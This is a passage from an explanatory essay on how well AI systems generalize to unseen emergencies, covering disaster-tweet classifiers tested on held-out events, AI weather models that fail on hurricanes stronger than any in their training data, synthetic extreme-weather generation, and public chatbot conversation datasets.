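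Corrections of disaster myths can also mislead a model if it learns them as rules without exceptions. A model that had learned simply that looting is a myth would have given poor advice to the police on St. Croix in 1989, when looting was widespread after Hurricane Hugo. Much of the research behind these corrections comes from Western industrialized countries, so, like the news, it neglects many disasters elsewhere.

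## Classifiers trained on one disaster's tweets and tested on another's

A pattern found in one set of disasters may not hold in the next, as the rule that looting is rare did not hold on St. Croix. For about ten years, researchers have measured this kind of failure with programs called classifiers that assign tweets (posts on Twitter, now X) to categories. During a flood or an earthquake, people post far more warnings, pleas for help, damage reports, prayers and advertisements than an emergency team can read, and classifiers are meant to let responders read the useful ones first.

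These classifiers are a direct test of how well training data cover disasters, because the next disaster is never in the data. Once it begins, volunteers can label some of its tweets and developers can retrain the classifier on them. In the first hours, though, the classifier has only labels from earlier disasters, so its accuracy depends on how well it generalizes from those to the new one.

### Leaving one disaster out

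HumAID, a widely used collection, contains about 77,000 tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. Human annotators sorted them into ten categories, such as injured or dead people, damage to infrastructure, requests for urgent needs, and sympathy. Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues merged seven public collections into one with 53 crises and more than 160,000 messages (*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios*, 2022).

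The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labeled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. With disasters this gives a flattering score, because tweets about the same flood end up in both parts and the classifier can benefit from having learned the name of the river. Leave-one-event-out testing reserves all of one disaster's tweets for the test and trains on the other disasters. Researchers repeat this with each disaster in turn and average the results:

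S = (1/K) Σ F(e),

where K is the number of disasters and F(e) is the score on disaster e of a classifier trained without any tweets from it.

In *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2022) trained BERT on 50,412 tweets from 51 crises to recognize 25 types of information. Its F1 score was 0.531 on held-out tweets from the same crises and 0.269 on tweets from 21 other crises.

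### Results from 2016 to 2022

Imran, Mitra and Srivastava (2016), in *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages*, studied tweets from five earthquakes and six floods. For each disaster, they trained a classifier on earlier disasters of the same type and tested it on 30 percent of the new disaster's labeled tweets. They then added the other 70 percent to the training data and tested again. The table gives the F-scores.

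| New disaster | Earlier disasters of the same type | Earlier labels only | With the new disaster's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica earthquake, 2012 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Guatemala earthquake, 2012 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Bohol earthquake, 2013 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Nepal earthquake, 2015 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Queensland floods, 2013 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Alberta floods, 2013 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
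| Manila floods, 2013 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Colorado floods, 2013 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sardinia floods, 2013 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Adding labeled tweets from the new disaster to the training data raised every score. Without them, the score did not rise steadily with the number of earlier disasters. Training on four earlier floods was nearly enough to classify tweets about the Colorado flood, but training on four earlier earthquakes left the classifier almost useless on tweets about the Nepal earthquake. Training on flood tweets to classify earthquake tweets, or the reverse, brought no consistent gain.

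*Rapid Classification of Crisis-Related Data on Social Networks using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Al Mannai and colleagues, 2016) tested neural networks that separate informative tweets from the rest. The measure was the chance that a network ranks a random informative tweet above a random uninformative one, where guessing gives 50 percent. Training on tweets from other disasters instead of the same one lowered this chance from 87 to 81 percent for the Nepal earthquake, from 94 to 86 for Cyclone Pam and from 81 to 62 for an earthquake in California. Training on both was slightly worse than training on the disaster's own tweets alone, because the tweets from other disasters greatly outnumbered them.

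Nguyen and colleagues therefore advised using old disasters' tweets only in the first few hours, then switching to the new disaster's labeled tweets once they arrived. They also found that accuracy improved on all four disasters when they added old tweets to the new disaster's training data, keeping only those that a classifier trained on the new disaster had labeled correctly.

A more capable model also lost accuracy on tweets about other disasters. Padhee, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis*, trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 966 tweets about Hurricane Dorian. It correctly classified 87.67 percent of other Dorian tweets and 82.12 percent of tweets about floods in Sri Lanka, but only 54.30 percent of tweets about Hurricane Harvey and 59.85 percent of tweets about Hurricane Maria. Harvey and Maria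 were Atlantic hurricanes like Dorian, so their tweets should have been easier to classify than the flood tweets if similarity between disasters were all that mattered.

Training on the same type of disaster was not enough for Seeberger and Riedhammer's classifiers either. Of all the event types, they scored worst on COVID-19, although the training data included three COVID-19 events. Seeberger and Riedhammer suggest that people in different regions wrote about the pandemic so differently that what the classifiers learned from one region did not apply to another. They did not test this, and tweets about COVID-19 may simply be harder to classify. But if they are right, the enormous amount of text about the pandemic may be a weaker guide to the next local COVID-19 outbreak than its volume suggests.

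### Why scores fall on a new disaster

Place names are one cause. Spiliopoulou, Medina Maza and colleagues (2020), in *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events*, give the example of a classifier trained on tweets about an earthquake in Los Angeles and then used for one in Seattle. The names of the damaged Los Angeles districts help identify important tweets about the first earthquake but not the second. The researchers calculated how much each word contributed to a classifier's decisions and found that an ordinary classifier gave heavy weight to locations and largely ignored phrases such as "mandatory evacuations".

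Label definitions also differ between data sets. Padhee and colleagues counted a tweet as informative only if it was about people requesting humanitarian help or about help on its way. The people who labeled the Harvey and Maria tweets followed different instructions. In one case, human labelers had marked an advertisement for a blouse called Irma as informative, while RoBERTa marked it as uninformative, which was correct under Padhee's definition. The low scores on Harvey and Maria therefore partly reflect the difference in instructions. The high score on Sri Lanka is also hard to interpret, because accuracy depends on the share of informative tweets in each set, which Padhee and colleagues do not report.

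Differences between labelers might also explain some of the failure on Nepal. Imran and colleagues combined labels from paid workers with labels that volunteers made during disasters, and the Nepal labels probably came from volunteers.

The share of irrelevant tweets also varies between disasters. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, 59 percent of the Nepal tweets were irrelevant, compared with about 6 percent of the tweets from the other disasters combined. An older type of classifier trained on those other disasters marked 2,046 of 2,261 Nepal tweets as informative, when only 922 were. Their neural network, trained on the same data, marked 892 as informative but misclassified 544 tweets overall.

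Some kinds of message are rare in some disasters. The training portion of HumAID includes 498 requests for urgent needs from Hurricane Maria but 14 from the 2016 wildfires in Canada, according to *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026). Eight of the ten disasters studied had no training tweets in the category for missing or found people, so a classifier trained only on those eight could not learn to recognize a search for a missing child.

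How well a classifier works on a new disaster also depends on language and vocabulary. About 90 percent of the tweets about the 2012 earthquake in Italy were in Italian. Adding them to training tweets from Costa Rica raised the score on tweets from Guatemala from 0.51 to 0.69, probably because Italian and Spanish share many words. The Italian tweets seem to have hurt performance on the Bohol earthquake in the Philippines, where most tweets were in English. Even within one language, a word can be used differently in different disasters. "Water" usually refers to the danger in a flood, but after an earthquake it more often refers to something people need.

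### Remedies

Seeberger and Riedhammer replaced the places, people, organizations, dates, numbers and hashtags in tweets with general markers, such as a single marker for all locations. They then continued BERT's pretraining on the altered tweets, hiding the markers more often than ordinary words, so that the model would learn how people write about disasters without learning which disaster they were writing about. The table compares the F1 scores.

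| Version of BERT | Crises in the training data | New crises |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.531 | 0.269 |
| Further pretraining on disaster tweets | 0.551 | 0.245 |
| Further pretraining with names replaced | 0.481 | 0.307 |

Ordinary pretraining on disaster tweets improved results on familiar crises but worsened them on new ones, while replacing the names had the opposite effect. A developer who tested only on familiar crises would have chosen the version that did worst in a new emergency. Replacing the names helped most with six urgent types of information, such as search and rescue, where the score on new crises rose from 0.236 to 0.306. That is still far below the unmodified model's score of 0.513 on these types in familiar crises.

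Spiliopoulou and colleagues tried to remove the clues automatically. Their system converts each tweet into a vector and passes it to two classifiers. The first judges whether the tweet is critical, and the second guesses which disaster it came from. Training adjusts the vectors to minimize

L_critical − λ L_event,

where each L measures the errors of one classifier and λ sets the weight of the second. The system therefore favors vectors from which the first classifier can do its job and the second cannot. Meanwhile, the second classifier keeps learning to find whatever clues remain.

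Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this by leaving out one disaster at a time within each type. With word vectors from BERT, the F1 score for critical tweets rose from 0.35 to 0.42 on floods, from 0.32 to 0.34 on earthquakes and from 0.33 to 0.35 on typhoons. On attacks, a varied group that included bombings and shootings, it fell from 0.26 to 0.25. When they trained on floods and typhoons together, the advantage disappeared. The method seems to need training events that are very similar to one another, which limits its use in an unfamiliar kind of emergency.

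Few-shot learning needs only a few labeled examples from the new disaster. Kruspe (2019), in *Few-shot tweet detection in emerging disaster events*, trained a network in advance to compare tweets. In a new disaster, a user supplies a few example tweets, and the network averages their vectors and measures how close each incoming tweet is to that average. With ten examples, it distinguished the disaster's tweets from random ones with an F1 score of 0.9. The network does not need retraining for the new disaster, but it does not sort the tweets it finds into types.

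*Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Learning for Fine-Grained Disaster Tweet Classification* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sorts tweets into seven categories, using five labeled tweets per category and a large number of unlabeled ones. The system guessed labels for the unlabeled tweets and trained on its most confident guesses. It was about 63 percent accurate on both wildfires and earthquakes, while a model that used only the 35 labeled tweets was 54 percent accurate on wildfires and 51 percent on earthquakes.

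They also trained it on earthquake tweets and tested it on flood tweets. Accuracy was 53 percent with five labels per category and 67 percent with ten. But 56 percent of the flood tweets belonged to one category, "rescue, volunteering and donations", so a program that always chose that category would have been 56 percent accurate, better than the five-label version and 11 points worse than the ten-label version.

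Transfer across languages and types of disaster works much better when the question is simple. Sánchez and colleagues asked only whether a tweet was related to a crisis. Training on English tweets about floods and explosions, they identified English tweets about earthquakes with an F1 score of 0.89. Training on other earthquakes gave 0.84, perhaps because the flood and explosion set had three times as many tweets. Classifiers trained on English tweets about other types of disaster also scored 0.86 on tweets about earthquakes in Spanish-speaking countries.

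These results are consistent with the poor transfer in Imran's experiments. Words for death, damage and rescue are common to most disasters and help identify tweets about them. Deciding whether a tweet is a request, an offer or a warning requires finer distinctions that vary more between disasters.

### Language models without event-specific training

Large language models can sort tweets using only a written description of the categories, with no labeled examples. Ativo and colleagues tested this on tweets from ten HumAID disasters. Across three prompts, GPT-4o's macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, was 0.60 to 0.61 on the validation tweets. It consistently did better than the newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1.

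Newer models are unlikely to understand tweets less well than older ones. Some of the remaining errors probably come from vague categories and inconsistent labels, which a better model cannot fix. Nguyen and colleagues reported agreement among human labelers of 0.70 to 0.85 on their data and noted that a computer generally cannot agree with people more often than people agree with one another. Adding a few labeled tweets to the prompt may not help much either. Ativo and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Imran, Ziaullah and colleagues in which doing so did not consistently improve language models' results.

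Ativo and colleagues compared GPT-4o with small models trained on up to 50 labeled tweets per category from the disaster itself, along with many unlabeled ones. The small models did better on only some of the disasters. In 2016, a classifier without labels from the new disaster did far worse than one that had them, but a general language model without such labels can now compete with small models that have a modest number. This weakens the advice to switch to event-specific training as soon as possible.

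That narrows the gap for the disasters in HumAID, but the test does not show how these models would do on a new one. The HumAID disasters all happened by 2019, and the labeled tweets were published in 2021. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included news about these disasters, and it may have included the labels. A fair equivalent of leave-one-event-out testing would use tweets from a disaster that began after the model's training text ended, labeled by people with the same instructions. Ativo and colleagues did not run such a test, and the models they tested are behind the current generation. There seem to be no comparable results for recent language models on CrisisBench, another combined set of disaster tweets, or CrisisFACTS, a shared task on summarizing disasters.

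Smaller models, which can run on a laptop when a disaster has cut off the internet, have more uneven results. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with up to 8 billion weights, using the same instructions as HumAID's human labelers. The best, Qwen3, had an F1 score of 0.894 for reports of injured or dead people but only 0.394 for requests for urgent needs. All the models wrongly marked many tweets as requests. Gemma 2 found 82 percent of the actual requests, but only 9 percent of the tweets it marked as requests were correct.

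Molek and colleagues could not explain the difference between categories. It did not depend on the categories' order in the prompt or on how concisely the instructions defined them. The rarity of requests for urgent needs probably contributes, because even a low error rate on the many other tweets produces more false alarms than there are real requests. These requests are among the messages responders most need to act on.

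### From sorting messages to deciding what to do

A correctly classified request for help may still contain too little information to act on. Molek and colleagues counted how many of six facts each request included: where people needed help, what had happened, what hazards might stop aid workers, how to reach the area, what people needed, and how many needed it. They based the list on a reporting format that British emergency services use. GPT-4o did the counting. One of the researchers checked 60 tweets from three categories by hand and agreed with 356 of GPT-4o's 360 judgments.

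| Facts stated | Requests for urgent needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 410 |
| 1 | 637 |
| 2 | 445 |
| 3 | 141 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 |

Only 18 of the 1,651 requests stated four or more facts, and 63 percent stated one or none. Reports of deaths and injuries were more detailed, with 9 percent stating at least four of the facts on a similar list. Gemma 3, a small model, selected 97 of the 1,651 requests, including 16 of the 18 that stated four or more facts, so a responder would have had 94 percent fewer tweets to read.

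The responder would still have to decide what to do about them. Suppose the duty officer with the silent river gauge receives a tweet saying that a nursing home needs help. A classifier can categorize it correctly from one sentence, and a person can check the answer in seconds. But to decide whether to send her only two boats there, she has to know how many residents can walk, whether the road is still open and who else might need the boats in the next hour. She also has to decide whether to wait for better information, and nobody will find out what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

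A classifier that generalized better across disasters would be more useful in a new flood, but it would not give an AI agent examples of the choices responders make. HumAID labels what people posted in 19 disasters, and none of its ten categories covers what responders knew or did when they read the posts.

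## Weather models tested on hurricanes stronger than any in their training data

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test than classifying disaster tweets, where researchers can seldom tell exactly why a model fails on a new disaster. Developers train AI weather models on a public record of the whole atmosphere, in which every storm has a measurable strength. Researchers can therefore delete the strongest storms, retrain a model and see whether it can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

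The deleted storms are gray swans for the retrained model. Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel introduced this term to climate science for hurricanes and other tropical cyclones that nobody has observed but that can be foreseen from physical knowledge. According to *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*, they considered a gray swan prediction useful only if it came with a probability.

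### How an AI weather model learns

A physics-based forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis instead of solving these equations. A reanalysis combines past observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the atmosphere everywhere at regular intervals. The usual one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

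FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, learns a function M such that

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where x is a map of 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, over the whole globe, and θ stands for the model's weights. The training program compares each predicted map with the actual one and adjusts θ to reduce the error. To forecast several days ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input.

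A weather model's error is usually the average squared difference between the forecast and the actual weather over the whole map, which favors ordinary weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. A model can therefore forecast cyclones badly and still have a low average error.

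Training a model to minimize squared error also pushes its forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. Meteorologists measure a storm's strength by the air pressure at its center, in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach 940 or 980 hPa. A forecast of 960 has a squared error of 400 in either case, while a forecast of 940 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half, for an average of 800. The model learns to forecast 960, even if its training data include many storms of 940. Uncertainty about a storm's location has a similar effect. A model that forecasts an intense storm slightly too far north is penalized both for the storm that did not appear there and for the one it missed, so forecasting a blurred, weaker storm gives a lower error.

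### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and on four reduced versions of those data. For one version, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which roughly meant removing all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. Each sample covers the whole world's weather at one moment, and they removed a quarter of the data in all. To test whether having less data affected the results, they made another version by removing the same number of samples at random while keeping the strong storms.

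The researchers trained five models on each version, starting from different random weights. Training all 25 took the equivalent of about 700 days on one high-end graphics processor. The researchers then tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5.

| Removed from the training data | Approximate share removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
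|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | Fairly good, though storms were somewhat too weak |
| Random samples without strong storms | 25% | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms | 25% | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the western Pacific | 13% | Many Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | 2% | Many Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

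The models trained without strong storms could forecast the first day of strengthening. As the real storms approached 988 hPa, the forecast storms almost stopped strengthening. When a forecast began with a storm already below 988 hPa, the models predicted that it would weaken back toward the range in their training data.

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the models trained on the full data or a randomly reduced set had Lee reaching Category 5, but about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms kept Lee's central pressure above 980 hPa for five days. An emergency manager relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, with no sign in them of a problem.

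Standard tests would not have revealed the problem either. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms. A storm's path depends mostly on winds over a large area, and these winds are not unusual even around very strong storms.

Sun and colleagues also considered whether the failure came from breaking a physical law. Away from the surface, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

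g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where g is gravity, ∂Z/∂r is the slope of a surface of constant pressure at distance r from the center, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the center. But the models trained on all the data violated it about as much and still forecast the strong storms fairly well. Building the equation into training would therefore not necessarily make up for missing storms.

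The experiment tested only one model and one kind of extreme, although Sun and colleagues expect similar results from newer models that learn in the same way. The model also had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 without any examples in between, and a model might succeed with a smaller gap.

### Strong storms in another ocean

Removing strong storms from only one ocean hurt the forecasts much less. The models trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm there. For 3 of 13 storms, they did about as well as the models trained on all the data. This was somewhat surprising because the data implicitly include location, so a model could have learned that western Pacific storms never pass a certain strength.

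The training data without strong tropical storms still included many winter storms at higher latitudes with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help with forecasting strong hurricanes. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes draw theirs from heat released by condensing water vapor. Examples of low pressure helped only if they came from the same process as in hurricanes.

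A storm in Dubai in April 2024 was new to that area but familiar elsewhere. About 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km on each side, while the most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, estimate that such rain comes about once in 154 years, with a 90 percent range from 38 to roughly 140,000 years. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm, while FuXi forecast less than 33 mm.

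GraphCast and AIFS could have forecast the Dubai storm by extrapolating from weaker storms nearby, or by applying what they learned from equally strong storms of the same kind in other places, which is called translocation. The training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with up to 126 mm of precipitation in 12 hours. The researchers therefore call the Dubai storm a regional gray swan. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data.

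To test whether GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms, researchers continued its training on altered data in which no storm of this kind outside Dubai produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged, so if it had, its forecasts there should have stayed as good. Instead, its rainfall forecast for Dubai in April 2024 dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly and its global accuracy barely changed.

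This is good evidence that GraphCast uses storms from elsewhere to forecast rain in Dubai. The hurricane experiment is better evidence about the effect of missing examples, because the altered data here contained false examples. They trained the model to predict only moderate rain from strong storms, which could have overridden a correct rule it had learned earlier. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a clear demonstration would require retraining GraphCast from random weights, which was too expensive.

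Strong examples in the training data were not always enough for accurate forecasts. The researchers examined the five heaviest rainfalls of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included heavier rain. Blurring probably explains part of this shortfall. FuXi, which blurs more than GraphCast, forecast 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead, so the storm's rarity was not the main reason for FuXi's poor five-day forecast.

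### Record heat and two kinds of forecast

Studies of record-breaking weather seem to disagree about whether AI models can forecast extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It counts a record whenever heat, cold or wind at a point on the map was more extreme than anything in the 1979–2017 data for that point and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many belonged to the same heat waves and storms, so there were far fewer separate events.

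Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, a physics-based model, across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

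Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. An AI model trained to minimize squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one possible outcome, which may be extreme. The more extreme the weather, the further an average would fall short of it, so the growing errors do not necessarily come from a cap.

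A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible weather. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN (also known as WeatherNext 2), on heat over land in 2022. The table shows how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in the ensemble, over lead times up to five days, and the improvement in the Brier score for forecasting records three days ahead.

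| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast | Improvement over the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% |

Much of the physics-based ensemble's weakness was therefore easy to correct, although the AI ensembles still scored better after the correction. These results cover one year and one kind of extreme, but they are evidence against Zhang and colleagues' expectation that ensembles trained on the same historical data would probably have similar trouble with record-breaking events.

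Neither study's test is quite like forecasting a hurricane stronger than any in the training data. Both define a record by place and month, so a temperature that breaks the July record in London can be common in Seville. Most of these records are probably new only to their region, and a model might forecast them from what it learned about similar events elsewhere. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms had no similar storm anywhere to learn from.

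### Better tracks and weak winds

Chalumeau and colleagues tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones that reached at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each time in a forecast, they turned the storm's predicted positions into a probability map and scored the probability it gave to the storm's actual position. In 2025, FGN scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90 percent of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts, and the operational version of GenCast did so on 78 percent. For the 2021 to 2023 storms, the AI models were trained only on ERA5 and their advantage was smaller, with GenCast scoring better than the physics-based ensemble on 68 percent of storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58 percent.

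These gains substantially help people planning an evacuation, who need to know which coast a storm will hit. They do not contradict the removal experiment, because no one had removed similar storms from the training data and because a storm's path depends on large-scale winds. The operational models still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference winds.

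Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

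The weak winds may partly come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Developers trained FGN and the operational GenCast on ERA5 first and then on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger storms, but the intensity of the models' forecasts still resembled ERA5 more closely. This looks similar to how maze agents kept preferring features of their first goal after retraining, but Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a resemblance does not establish the cause.

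Better data on known storms seem to help AI models forecast cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which is trained on a historical database of cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were about as accurate as those the leading operational models made a day or more later. It can also produce 1,000 forecasts at a time, which capture rare events better than the usual 50. The results weaken the case that AI models must underestimate intensity, but they do not show how the model would perform on a storm stronger than any in its database.

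### Making the missing storms

The usual remedy for rare examples is to give them more weight in training, which cannot help when the data contain no examples. Sun and colleagues also doubt that generative AI models can supply the missing examples, since nobody has shown that such models can produce realistic extremes beyond their training data. Physics-based simulation is more promising because its equations still apply to storms that have never happened.

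Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, turned an ordinary hurricane into an extraordinary one. Hurricane Fiona traveled north over the Atlantic in 2022 and reached Canada. Hurricane Sandy, in 2012, made an unusual westward turn and struck the East Coast of the United States. The researchers searched for small changes to the atmosphere of 22 September 2022 that would make Fiona behave like Sandy two days later. They used NeuralGCM, which solves equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for what its grid cannot represent. Their search minimized

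J = (h − g)² + αD + βN,

where h measures the surface pressure forecast near the place where Sandy came ashore, g is a target for a very deep storm, D is the size of the changes to the starting conditions and N measures short-lived noise. At each of 1,000 steps, the program calculated how changing the starting conditions would affect J and adjusted them slightly to reduce it.

The altered Fiona turned west and reached 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in an unaltered simulation of Fiona and 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changing a jet stream trough that then merged with the hurricane. Four other hurricanes also became storms deeper than Sandy.

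The result depends heavily on α, which determines how far the search may depart from the real atmosphere. Multiplying α by five gave a storm of about 940 hPa, and multiplying it by ten gave 950. With no penalty on the changes, the pressure fell to 896. None of 1,000 random changes to the starting conditions produced a storm remotely like the altered Fiona, and the air in its trough was about as cold as the records for that time of year at weather stations in Virginia. The search therefore finds a storm that the simulation allows but doesn't estimate how likely it is, which limits its practical use by Lin and Emanuel's standard.

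The simulated hurricanes are also crude because the grid was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. For most of the two days, the unaltered simulation put Fiona's pressure at about 985 to 990 hPa, while the real storm was at 930 to 935. Finer-grid versions of NeuralGCM reproduced the altered storm at 927 and 929 hPa, but even these results leave open how a realistic hurricane core would behave.

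Rare-event sampling can provide the missing probabilities. In a simple version, a program runs 1,000 simulations of the atmosphere and regularly stops the 500 furthest from producing an extreme. It replaces them with slightly altered copies of the other 500. Each round halves the share of possible outcomes that the simulations represent, so after ten rounds all 1,000 together represent outcomes with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 (1/2¹⁰). Without this selection, the program would need about a million simulations to find as many of these outcomes.

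Selection works only if the program can identify early which simulations are heading toward an extreme. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses an AI model to help identify them and a physics-based climate model to simulate the weather. Both studies by Sun and colleagues suggest adding extremes made this way to the training data of AI weather models, but neither tested whether a retrained model would then forecast real gray swans.

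Simulated storms also contain the simulator's errors. Wessel and colleagues found that heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted, so an AI model trained on that ensemble could learn to underestimate how often records occur. It is also hard to insert a simulated storm into a map of the world's weather without creating impossible conditions around it.

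Forecasters can instead combine AI and physics-based models directly. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites research on the July 2023 floods in North China. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when the AI model Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at the edges of its map, compared with 3 days ahead when an American physics-based model supplied them.

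### From storms to text about crises

Some of these findings probably apply to language models. FourCastNet's global scores did not reveal that its training data contained no strong hurricanes, and a language model's scores on general tests might not reveal that its training data lack text about some kind of emergency. The results on translocation support collecting accounts of many different crises. An account of a flood in Bangladesh could help an agent respond to one in Louisiana if the two floods pose similar problems. But an account of a different kind of emergency may be no more useful than winter storms were for forecasting hurricanes, even if the number of deaths is the same.

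Language model pretraining probably doesn't cause anything closely like the blurring of weather forecasts. A language model predicts probabilities, so it can represent two very different outcomes without averaging them. In this it resembles GenCast and FGN more than FourCastNet. Text can also describe events that have never happened, as in evacuation plans, war games and novels, whereas FourCastNet learned only from maps of actual weather. A language model's training data may therefore include material about a gray swan that a weather model's data lacks.

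Removing a kind of crisis from a text corpus would be harder than removing hurricanes from ERA5. Every strong storm can be identified by its pressure, but any memoir or sermon may mention a siege or famine. There is also no common scale for judging whether a siege is worse than any in the data. A text corpus covers only what people wrote down, while ERA5 estimates the weather at every point on its grid, even where nobody recorded it.

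The largest difference between weather and human crises is that human crises have no governing equations. Researchers can simulate how water spreads over a valley, and to some extent how a virus spreads through a population, but they can't simulate from first principles how a frightened crowd or a divided cabinet will act. Anyone who generates synthetic scenarios for a language model has to supply those reactions from records, from judgment or from another model trained on much the same text. A physics-based model could produce a thousand plausible floods for a duty officer whose river gauge has stopped reporting, but no equation could predict how many families would ignore a second warning after last year's false alarm.

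## Emergencies in post-training data, and synthetic scenarios to fill the gaps

Researchers can find every strong hurricane in a weather model's training data by searching for low pressure, but outsiders cannot search the data that turn a company's language model into an assistant or agent. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies often keep their instruction-tuning data private, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that they hold back users' questions for competitive reasons. The public evidence comes from a few open projects and from people who used free chatbots and agreed to share their conversations.

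### What people ask chatbots

Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 and collected about a million conversations. They used a small model to classify the opening requests of 1,000 sampled conversations. About 62 percent asked for general assistance or creative writing, 14 percent for analysis or an explanation of a decision, and 7 percent for computer code. These categories describe tasks rather than subjects, so a question about evacuating a town could fall into several of them.

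Zheng and colleagues collected another million conversations on a website that offered 25 models. To identify the subjects, they converted prompts from 100,000 English conversations to vectors and grouped nearby vectors into 20 clusters. GPT-4 then summarized the prompts closest to the center of each cluster. Five clusters were about coding and software, and three were about unsafe subjects. Zheng and colleagues caution that scripts may have produced some of the prompts and that the mixture may not match real use. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) divided 295,000 of the conversations into 150 clusters and found about 132,000 with knowledge questions, 53,000 about coding and 9,000 with role-play. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, shows that WildChat has a larger share of creative writing.

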